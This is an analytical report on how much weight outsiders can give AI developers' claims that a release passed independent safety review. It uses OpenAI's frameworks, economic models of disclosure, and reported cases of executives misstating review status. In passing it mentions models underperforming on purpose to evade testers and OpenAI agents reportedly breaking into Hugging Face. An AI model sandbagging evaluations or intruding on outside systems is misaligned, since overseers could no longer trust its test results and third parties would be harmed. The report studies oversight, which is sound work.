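# How far to believe AI developers who say a model release passed independent safety review

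## What does a developer mean by saying that a release was independently reviewed?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. They often tell the public, their own boards or a regulator that someone outside the team releasing the model looked at the results. This report calls such a statement a review claim, and the person or body that looked at the results the reviewer. Reviewers range from a group of the company's own staff to a government laboratory. Outsiders can rarely watch them work, so they usually have to rely on the developer's wording alone. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a convenient developer to study closely because it has published both its internal rules and several review claims.

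### How a model reaches release

A developer trains a model by running data through it and adjusting the numbers that determine its output. The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testers often get an early checkpoint while training continues, so the version they examine can differ from the one customers receive.

The developer's safety framework is its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI put its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first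 time it had put any model at that level.

Under the 2025 framework, the route to a decision runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it asks for a "deep dive", which can include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.
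3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could come about, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk left over. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse, monitoring users, and limiting who gets access.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or asks for different or stronger safeguards.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

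The developer publishes a system card with the model, a document reporting its tests, the risks and the safeguards. OpenAI's cards cover safety evaluations, limits of performance, social risks such as bias, and the results of deliberate attacks on the model, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* from February 2025. The company reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety.

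This procedure is changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. In the breach, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The company also wants safety cases, a term from other safety-critical industries for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, though it called full safety cases an aspiration. So a claim that "the model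 passed review" could now refer to a decision made months before anyone outside the company could use the model.

### Who the reviewer can be

The kind of reviewer closest to the developer is an internal advisory group such as OpenAI's. Its members work for the company, and the company's leadership can overrule them. They count as independent reviewers only to the extent that they are separate from the team releasing the model, and a group of company leaders may not be very separate from that team.

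A board safety committee, made up of company directors who oversee safety, is one step further removed. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the business and can require the business to reduce a risk. Some companies have also shared a committee with a commercial partner. In the GPT-4 period, OpenAI and Microsoft had the Deployment Safety Board to clear risky releases. A partner's representatives don't answer to the developer's management, but the partner may well want to sell the product.

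Another group is hired evaluators, outside organisations that test a company's models by agreement with it. METR, for example, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or scheme. "Hired" is slightly loose because some evaluators decline payment. OpenAI offers to pay all of its evaluators, and the payment never depends on the result, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a closer arrangement, in which an evaluator's staff work with access to the developer's internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the evaluators as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and their subjects range from covert misbehaviour to the monitoring of training.

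Government institutes are more independent of the developer, because the state funds them and sets their mandate. The American and British AI safety institutes both evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 models under agreements with the company.

The reviewer most independent of the developer would be an auditor required by law, because the developer could not choose to go without one. A legal compliance document does not prove that such an auditor exists. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists external audits, but they cover information security. On the safety of a release, OpenAI wrote only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

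A developer could mean any of these by "independent." OpenAI has used the word for both its own directors on the SSC and outside laboratories. When a developer doesn't name the reviewer, readers should probably assume it was one of the kinds closer to the developer.

### What the verbs commit a developer to

Review claims lean on a small stock of verbs, and the differences between them are larger than they sound.

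| Wording | What makes it true | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| was briefed | Somebody told the reviewer about the tests | Whether the reviewer saw any data or could ask for more |
| tested | The reviewer ran some version of the model | Whether customers got that version, and what the reviewer concluded |
| reviewed | The reviewer looked at the model, at results or at a method | Which of these, and whether the reviewer was satisfied |
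| raised no objection | The reviewer had a chance to object and did not | Whether the reviewer knew enough to object |
| approved | The reviewer said yes | Whether a no would have stopped the release |
| could have refused | The reviewer had the power to block the release | Whether the reviewer looked at all |

The entries in the table describe different kinds of things, so they don't form a scale from weak to strong. Being briefed, testing and reviewing are activities, approval is an outcome, and a right of refusal exists whether or not anybody uses it. A committee may have a veto without having examined anything, and an evaluator that ran the model for weeks may have no say in the release. A developer that wants to make a strong claim has to combine several of these, for instance by saying that an evaluator tested the final version, recommended release, and could have stopped it.

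"Reviewed" is the vaguest of the six terms. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI trained them further to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. It asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks, but not to repeat the experiment. The review was substantive because the assessors' recommendations changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others. For GPT-5, by contrast, OpenAI had biology experts try their own scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing and score how much it would help a novice. "Outside experts reviewed the model" would be a fair summary of either exercise, so a reader could not tell from it which had taken place.

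A developer's claim that a release was "reviewed" is much more specific when it includes the result. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "reviewed the results" of the tests and "determined" that neither model reached the High threshold in any tracked area. Readers learn what the group looked at and what it concluded, and they can look up the threshold. The weakness is that the reviewer is the company's own advisory group.

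The word "approved" can also mislead. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the advisory group can recommend "approving deployment", but the leadership makes the final decision. The company could therefore truthfully announce that the group had approved a release, even if the group had no power to prevent it.

### Six facts a full claim would state

Since no single verb is enough, it is better to ask what a complete claim would contain. Six facts cover most of it.

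1. Who reviewed. For a committee this means the people who sat on it at the time, as well as its name.
2. Which checkpoint the reviewer saw, and with which safeguards switched on. Outside testers in cybersecurity and biology have worked on OpenAI's models both with and without safeguards, so some of their findings concern a model no customer will ever use. The problem also runs forward in time. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that the company fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, so one review can stand behind several later products.
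3. Against what standard. "Safe under our framework" depends heavily on the framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its governance framework for regulators, OpenAI includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Those bars are far apart, and the same company uses both.
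4. With what access and how much time. A tester who can read a model's written reasoning may catch it underperforming on purpose, which a tester who sees only the answers can miss.
5. With what power over the decision. The reviewer might advise, delay or veto, or might simply receive a report.
6. Where an outsider can read the reviewer's own words. A developer's summary of a review is a different document from the review. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted Apollo's terms for its work inside OpenAI: Apollo will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations.

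When a one-line announcement leaves out some of these facts, a reader can conclude less from the announcement alone. The omission doesn't show that the developer is hiding something, because a system card may supply some of the missing facts.

### The o1 statement of September 2024

On 16 September 2024, OpenAI announced changes to its safety committee in *An update on our safety & security practices*, which mentioned its new reasoning model, o1, in passing. OpenAI wrote that the committee and the board "reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 release". It also wrote that the committee had reviewed the criteria OpenAI used to judge o1's "fitness for launch" and the results of the safety evaluations.

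OpenAI named the committee that reviewed o1. It also listed four directors, Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, as members of a committee that "will become" independent, but it did not say in the announcement who was on the committee when it reviewed o1.

The announcement does not say which checkpoint was reviewed. That autumn, "o1" could mean either o1-preview or o1 itself. The announcement refers to a system card for o1-preview, which was already out, while OpenAI dates the card for o1 to December. The company's later account of government testing treats them as separate models. The committee most likely looked at results for o1-preview, but a reader cannot confirm this. OpenAI also did not say which safeguards the assessment covered.

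OpenAI only partly explained the standard used in the review. The committee looked at OpenAI's own criteria, but the company did not specify them in its claim. It may have meant the rule in its framework at the time, which allowed release only if a model's risk was rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. If the committee questioned the criteria themselves, that was more useful than checking results against them, but OpenAI did not report what the committee thought of the criteria.

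The claim includes no details about access or timing, so a reader cannot tell whether the review came before the release. The German technology site heise online nevertheless wrote, in *OpenAI founds independent body*, that the members had reportedly reviewed the model before publication. That goes further than OpenAI's wording, which gave no timing and referred to criteria and results, not the model. The mistake seems easy to make, and it benefits the developer even though the developer has said nothing false.

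OpenAI also only partly explained what power the committee had. It said the committee, together with the full board, would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". That passage is about what the committee "will" do, so it does not settle what the committee could have done about o1. OpenAI summarised the committee's general recommendations without quoting it, and reported no finding on o1, favourable or otherwise.

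The claim therefore answers one of the six questions reasonably well and two in part. It doesn't specify which checkpoint was reviewed or what access the reviewer had, and it doesn't quote the reviewer. Read literally, it would still be true if the committee had looked at the results after the launch and disliked them, though that may be an uncharitable guess about what happened.

OpenAI's November 2026 wording is looser still. The company wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient at each stage "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by" the SSC. That would be true even if no review happened, whereas in 2024 the company at least said that it had carried out a review of a particular release. "Reviewed with" is also weaker than "reviewed by", since it could describe a meeting in which the people who made the decision talk it through with the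 group. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, staff submitted a Capabilities Report on every covered model, and the advisory group reviewed it.

The 2026 sentence can be read more generously, because it covers research and internal use as well as public release. That means many more decisions, and it would be odd to send every change to a test environment to a board committee. OpenAI also wrote that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, so some review is compulsory. But OpenAI did not say in that passage who carries out the compulsory review, and the two bodies it named appear only after "may". Readers would need a separate statement about a given model to know whether either body examined it.

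## When does a claim of approval tell an outsider anything?

A developer might make a stronger claim than OpenAI made about o1 by announcing that a named reviewer approved a named release. To an outsider who can't see the review, the announcement is evidence that the release is safe only if developers are more likely to announce approval for a safe release than for an unsafe one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds: a 70% chance that a release is adequately safe means odds of 7 to 3. The rule is then

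odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the developer makes the claim if the release is adequately safe, divided by the probability that it makes the claim if the release is not. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds that the release is safe. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) bases a general theory of favourable evidence on this ratio. It calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, and good news if it becomes more probable as quality rises. A true claim of approval can therefore be neutral, if the developer was just as likely to make it about an unsafe release.

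### An invented example

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 releases, 1,400 (70%) are adequately safe. A reviewer examines every release and approves 95% of the adequate ones and 20% of the inadequate ones. The reviewer therefore correctly approves 1,330 releases, mistakenly approves 120, and refuses 70 adequate and 480 inadequate ones. After a refusal, the developer claims approval anyway with probability f.

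| False claims after a refusal (f) | Claims about adequate releases | Claims about inadequate releases | Chance that a release with a claim is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (0) | 1,330 | 120 | 92% |
| One time in ten (0.1) | 1,337 | 168 | 89% |
| Half the time (0.5) | 1,365 | 360 | 79% |
| Always (1) | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |

The likelihood ratio is (0.95 + 0.05f) / (0.20 + 0.80f), where f is the share of refusals after which developers falsely claim approval. It falls from 4.75 when developers never lie to 1 when they always do, which leaves the outsider at their initial 70% confidence. Most of the fall occurs at low values of f. The reviewer mainly refuses inadequate releases, so false claims are mainly about inadequate releases too. The outsider can be at least 90% confident only if developers lie after no more than about 6% of refusals.

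The starting figure also matters. A sceptic who began at 30% would reach only 67% after hearing a claim from a developer that never lies, so a sceptic and an optimist can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the release.

An outsider can also learn little or nothing from an honest claim. If the reviewer is lenient and approves 90% of inadequate releases, a truthful claim of approval raises the outsider's confidence that the release is adequate from 70% to only 71%. A developer may also say only that the model was "reviewed", without giving the verdict, as OpenAI did with o1. If every model gets a review, that statement is true of all 2,000 releases, and the outsider's confidence stays at 70%.

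### Claims that nobody can check

An outsider can't look up f, but can ask how often a developer would find it worthwhile to lie. That question is behind the economic theory of cheap talk, which covers statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot verify.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the theory with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who doesn't. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. In the first version, Sally would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, so she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, so she would say her ability is high whether or not it is, and the employer learns nothing. Sally can make the claim just as easily in both versions, but it is informative in the first because she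 and the employer want the same outcome.

A developer whose model failed its review is usually closer to the second Sally, since it wants customers and regulators to think the model passed. If outsiders put 92% confidence in every claim of approval, each such developer would gain by claiming approval, and f would rise until the claim was uninformative and outsiders' confidence was back at 70%. The 92% in the table is therefore justified only if something keeps developers from falsely claiming approval.

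*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case between these extremes, in which the speaker wants the listener to believe something somewhat different from the truth. It proves that the speaker then reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that more information can get through when the two sides' preferences are closer.

For example, suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she wants the employer to think it is 0.1 higher than it is. The employer can't rely on an exact figure from her, because she would always inflate it. But she can credibly report whether her ability is below or above 0.3. An employer who hears the lower grade will guess 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears the higher grade will guess 0.65. If her true ability is 0.25, she wants the employer to guess 0.35. The lower grade gets her closer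 to that, so she reports it truthfully. If she wanted to seem better by 0.25 or more, the employer couldn't believe even these two grades and would have to ignore her.

Part of this fits AI developers rather well. A developer doesn't want its own model to help someone commit mass murder, so its interests overlap with the public's on the very worst dangers, and it might credibly convey a coarse message such as "we don't think this one is catastrophic". The overlap is much weaker for a borderline release, where the developer collects the revenue and other people bear most of the risk. Outsiders also need a reviewer's verdict most for borderline releases.

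The theory also assumes that lying carries no penalty, which is too strong. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a penalty for false messages and found that as it shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. A small penalty therefore improves communication only slightly. Farrell and Rabin did note that people lie less than game theory predicts. In one bargaining experiment they cited, the subjects did better by talking than was possible in theory, apparently because some told the truth against their own interest. That may not extend to a company's announcements, which several departments may have edited.

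### Claims that anybody can check

Outsiders can learn much more from a developer's claims if they can verify them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or be vague but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. Suppose the seller announces "at least six". A seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and got a better price, so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, any seller with at least one apple does best by disclosing the exact number.

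Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport. His proof relies on a rational buyer's estimates being right on average. If vagueness made some products look better than they are, it would have to make others look worse, and the sellers of those others would disclose their data. He also ruled out the possibility that buyers ignore the salesman. Buyers can always consistently ignore cheap talk, but ignoring a precise report that they can verify would throw away useful information.

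If every release in the invented example is reviewed, and developers announce every real approval and no false ones, then the developers who stay silent are exactly those the reviewer refused. Of these, 70 have adequate releases and 480 have inadequate ones, so an outsider who hears nothing should put the chance that a release is adequate at about 13%. A refused developer gains nothing by staying silent, because outsiders would reach the same estimate if it published the refusal.

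Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that verification helps. In the experiments Frechette (2017) presented, senders were more informative when their information was verifiable, and receivers responded to it more.

Grossman's result depends on conditions that AI developers mostly don't meet. If they did, a law against false statements would be enough, and no one would need to require them to publish their reviews. Grossman himself distinguished between laws that forbid lying and laws that compel disclosure.

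He assumes that an outsider can check the claim for free. He contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too imprecise to verify. "Independently reviewed" is closer to the boast. "METR tested this checkpoint for three weeks and recommended release" would be easier to verify, provided METR was free to confirm or deny it.

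Grossman also assumes that buyers draw the harshest conclusion the words allow, but real readers often draw the most favourable one. OpenAI's o1 statement left the timing of the review unclear, and the German news site took it to mean that the review came before publication. Grossman's buyers would have supposed that it came afterwards.

A third assumption, that disclosure has almost no downside, can fail. A full review of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons could help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Some developers will therefore withhold a favourable report for good reasons, and an outsider who assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable will misjudge them.

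Grossman proposed that when buyers can't verify quality, the seller can guarantee against a visible event instead. A car's build quality is hard to describe, but it is easy to see whether the car breaks down, and only a seller of good cars can afford a generous guarantee against breakdown on the same terms. In his model, a seller who offers less than full cover reveals that the product is worse than it looks. An AI developer could in principle promise to pay for harm its model causes, but this would work poorly for the dangers that matter most in release decisions. They are rare, it may be hard to establish that the model was responsible, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

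### When silence is ambiguous

Everything above assumes that the listener knows there is something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer in his model can verify both the product data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that others study what happens when the buyer can't verify such a statement.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examines why managers withhold news that would move their company's share price without affecting its earnings. One of his explanations is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. Managers with good news announce it, but those with bad news can keep quiet and look the same as managers with no news, who can't prove they have none. Investors mark down silent companies somewhat, but they can't assume the worst of all of them, so some bad news stays hidden.

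Suppose only half of the 2,000 releases are reviewed, chosen without regard to how safe they are, and developers still truthfully announce every approval. The releases with no announcement now include 1,000 that nobody reviewed, 700 of them adequate, and 275 that reviewers refused to approve, 35 of them adequate. That makes 735 adequate releases out of 1,275, so an outsider who hears no announcement about a release should put the chance that it is adequate at about 58%.

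Publishing a refusal would lower outsiders' confidence to 13%, while silence leaves it at 58%, so a developer with a refusal has a strong incentive to say nothing. Refusals are easier to hide when reviews are rarer. If only a tenth of releases were reviewed, silence would leave outsiders' confidence at 68%, barely below where it began.

Much therefore depends on whether outsiders know a review took place, even if they never learn the result. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, models investors who sometimes find out whether a company has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news the company is willing to disclose. For AI, the equivalent would be a public notice at the start of each review, naming the model and the reviewer. The notice would contain no sensitive findings, but in the example it would lower outsiders'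 estimate from 58% to 13% whenever no result was published.

Random selection is the weakest assumption in applying Dye's idea to AI developers, because a developer usually decides whether to ask for a voluntary review and may not ask if it expects a refusal. Suppose half of all releases still get a review, but these are 840 of the adequate ones and only 160 of the inadequate ones. If a developer says nothing, outsiders should then put the chance that its release is adequate at about 51% instead of 58%. If it honestly claims approval, the chance is 96%, slightly higher than under random selection, because fewer inadequate releases reach the reviewer.

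The two models support different readings of the o1 statement. Grossman's supports the harshest reading, that the review was late and unfavourable, if outsiders knew that the committee had reached a finding and that OpenAI could freely publish it. Dye's supports a milder one, since outsiders didn't know whether the committee had reached any finding on o1. The milder reading seems more reasonable because the statement was a brief passage in an announcement about committee membership. It would be less reasonable if the statement had appeared in a system card, where readers expect to find any verdict.

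### Choosing which verdict to publish

A developer can also consult several reviewers and announce only the answer it likes. Suppose each release in the example has three reviewers who make mistakes independently, with the same error rates as before. Virtually every adequate release will get at least one approval, but so will about 49% of the inadequate ones. If the developer publishes one approval whenever it has one, an outsider who hears an honest claim can be about 83% confident that the release is adequate. With ten reviewers, that would fall to 72%.

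An outsider who doesn't know about the other reviewers will believe at 92% instead, and will be overconfident without anybody having lied to them.

Milgrom also analysed this situation, using a salesman whose buyer can absorb only a few of many pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. The buyer can make this discount because he knows how many pieces of data there are, but outsiders don't usually know how many people a developer consulted.

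Suppose the outsider does know there were three reviews, and the developer has room to publish all three verdicts. A developer with two approvals would have published both, so if only one appears, the outsider can infer that the other two reviewers refused. Exactly one approval in three is rare for an adequate release and common for an inadequate one, so the chance that the release is adequate falls to about 4%. The same true sentence, "an independent reviewer approved this model", can therefore imply a 92%, 83% or 4% chance of adequacy, depending on what the reader knows about the reviews behind it.

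Real reviewers are less independent of each other than the ones in the example. Two evaluators that rely on similar tests, or on the same briefing from the developer, tend to miss the same problems. A favourable second opinion therefore adds less evidence, and a developer is less likely to get a friendlier one by shopping around.

### What a reviewer has reason to reveal

So far we have assumed that reviewers make errors at fixed rates. But reviewers also have interests, which may influence how much the public learns.

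Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier that inspects a seller's quality and chooses what to tell buyers. He found that in a class of markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and can still take a large share of the gains from trade. Roughly, buyers assume the worst about a seller with no certificate, so sellers will pay for one. A mediocre seller would pay little for a certificate showing its exact quality, because it would gain little from it. It would pay much more for one showing only that it cleared a low bar, because buyers would then judge it by the average quality of all the sellers who cleared the bar.

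Pass-or-fail labels are common outside AI. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing firm, and notes that such certifiers typically keep the exact test results confidential. It also contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives the appliance's expected energy cost.

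Lizzeri's certifier is a monopolist that maximises its income and decides what to publish. AI evaluators fit that description badly, because there are several of them and some decline payment. The developer also has much more say over publication than Lizzeri's sellers do, because it controls access to the model. Auditors and credit-rating agencies, which also work for the firms they judge, may be a closer comparison.

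Two of Lizzeri's results are useful anyway. The first is that a certificate can be genuine and still give an outsider little information, like the lenient reviewer's approval in the invented example, at 71%. The second is that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. An outsider should be careful with the second result, because Lizzeri did not show that competition must have this effect, and competition for a developer's business could also reward the evaluator that asks the fewest awkward questions.

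Certification that reveals little can still lead sellers to improve their products. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models a seller who chooses a product's quality. In the model, a certifier's presence raises quality, though less than full information would. A developer that expects a review might likewise fix problems beforehand. That would raise the 70% the outsider started with, even if the announcement itself added nothing.

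### Can reputation keep developers honest?

Defenders of developers' claims have a serious reply to the cheap-talk argument. A developer that releases new models every few months needs people to believe its later claims. Its employees may know what the reviewer concluded, and one of them might disclose it. Some false statements are also illegal. These risks discourage lying, so f could be close to zero even though outsiders can't check a particular claim.

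*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives a standard economic model of this kind of restraint. As Rasmusen summarised it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), sellers expect future prices above their costs, and they keep quality high so as not to lose those future profits. Grossman left reputation out of his model by assuming that buyers and sellers never meet again, because he wanted to give concealment its best chance.

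Roughly, a developer has no incentive to lie if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the resulting loss, is greater than the gain from being believed. If one lie in twenty is exposed, the loss has to be more than twenty times the gain. Exposure is more likely if staff are free to speak or the reviewer has the right to contradict the developer in public. It may be unlikely when only a few directors know what a board committee concluded and they are bound to confidentiality.

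AI differs most from ordinary products in what a developer loses when its product turns out to be unsafe. Someone who buys badly made shoes finds out within months and shops elsewhere. A chatbot with poor safeguards against biological weapons works well for nearly everyone who uses it, and if something goes wrong, the victims may never have been customers. So buyers learn little about safety from using the product, and have little reason of their own to leave when they hear about a problem. Regulators, employees and business clients who need to show that they were careful are more likely to react.

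A company that expects plenty of future business is less likely to risk it by making a false claim than one that is short of money or believes the next release will settle who leads the industry. Exposure after two years is also a mild punishment if the false claim helped the company win paying customers in the meantime.

A false claim damages a developer's reputation only if somebody can show that it is false. A developer that worries about exposure can therefore protect itself either by telling the truth or by choosing words that would be true in any event. "Approved by METR on 3 March" is risky to invent because METR can quickly deny it. Nobody could show that "reviewed by our safety committee" was false if the committee met at all. So the reply holds best for a specific claim about a named outside reviewer who is free to answer, made by a company with much to lose and many releases ahead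 of it. It is weakest for a vague claim about an internal body.

Even where this argument holds, reputation lowers only f. The developer in the example could be completely honest and still consult three reviewers, publish one approval and leave a well-informed outsider at 83%.

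## What was found when such claims were checked?

No one has published a check of most review claims. The best-documented exceptions concern OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, and they came to light as by-products of a leadership dispute and a lawsuit. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, and reporters spent years reconstructing the dispute. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, sued the company in 2024, and several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026.

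Most of the detail comes from two journalistic investigations. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote a book about OpenAI based on insiders' accounts. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word article in the New Yorker in April 2026, which Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed in an interview for Lawfare. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the article drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal memos, which Farrow and Marantz described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

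### Three GPT-4 features and one approval

According to Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the company's joint safety body with Microsoft, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the DSB had approved only one. In Farrow's account, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner found out by asking for the documentation, which showed that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. If both accounts are right, the one enhancement the DSB approved was among the less controversial.

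Altman's claim was strong by this report's standards because he named the reviewer, the features and the verdict. It was also false, but a light check could have missed that. If Toner had looked up only one of the three features at random, she would have had a one in three chance of finding a genuine approval and checking no further.

The evidence is fairly good but second-hand. Two sets of reporters give compatible accounts, though they may have relied on the same people, and neither the DSB's records nor the minutes of the board meeting are public. Toner voted to fire Altman, so she isn't a neutral source. The documents could show what the DSB approved, but not what Altman believed when he spoke. He might have thought one approval covered the whole package, or expected the other two to follow.

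### The test in India

Also in 2022, Microsoft gave some Bing users in India a version of GPT-4 without telling them. The DSB had not reviewed this version. Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relayed the New Yorker's findings.

Nobody seems to have told the directors that the DSB had cleared this test. They knew only that a joint body existed to review such releases, and heard nothing to suggest that anyone had bypassed it. Tasha McCauley, another director, learned of the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

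What Altman knew is less clear. Hagey faults him for not telling the board, which assumes he knew about the test. Madhyamam Online wrote that OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test. Perhaps "leadership" means the board. If Altman did not know, he was not concealing the test when he stayed silent at the meeting, and Microsoft and whoever at OpenAI gave the advice were responsible for the failure.

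The firmest fact in any of the OpenAI cases is that the test took place, because Microsoft reversed its own denial. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw had told the New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, but the company later confirmed that it was. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also described the episode when she testified at the Musk trial. AIChief reported that she did not think the model itself posed a significant risk, but she believed a company needs to follow its safety process reliably before the technology becomes more powerful.

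An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement. Toner could check a specific assertion against documents, while McCauley had nothing to ask about until somebody happened to tell her. The same thing happened with the public launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast that Fortune (2024) covered. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for one of Musk's companies, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before that launch.

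### The model that supposedly needed no review

The third case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati was then the company's chief technology officer. In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not have to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath that CEO Sam Altman* (2026). Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth.

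Altman claimed that the model was exempt from review, not that anyone had approved it. If Murati had accepted this, there would have been no review to make claims about later. He attributed the decision to a department, so she could check his claim by asking its head.

Murati's testimony is better evidence than the press accounts of the first case because she spoke under penalty of perjury about two conversations she took part in. She also doesn't seem to have been settling a score. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. But she now runs her own AI company, and by Hagey's account she had shared her doubts about Altman with directors before the firing and had helped to document his conduct.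 The testimony also leaves room for a misunderstanding, since lawyers often give qualified advice and a busy executive may hear "probably not required" as "not required", though Murati evidently didn't think this had happened.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further than this evidence, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer's role was to explain what Molo's claims would mean if proven, so his answer is not evidence that the model skipped review. Murati's testimony supports only the claim that Altman made a false statement.

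### The replies, the law firm and the verdict

When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyers confronted him with the testimony of Murati, Toner and others. He answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). OpenAI's general defence was that Musk had sued to undermine a competitor of his own AI company (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Musk's motive is a good reason to be careful with his lawyers' summaries, but it has less bearing on what Murati said she heard from Kwon. Neither reply explains what happened with the three enhancements or the legal department.

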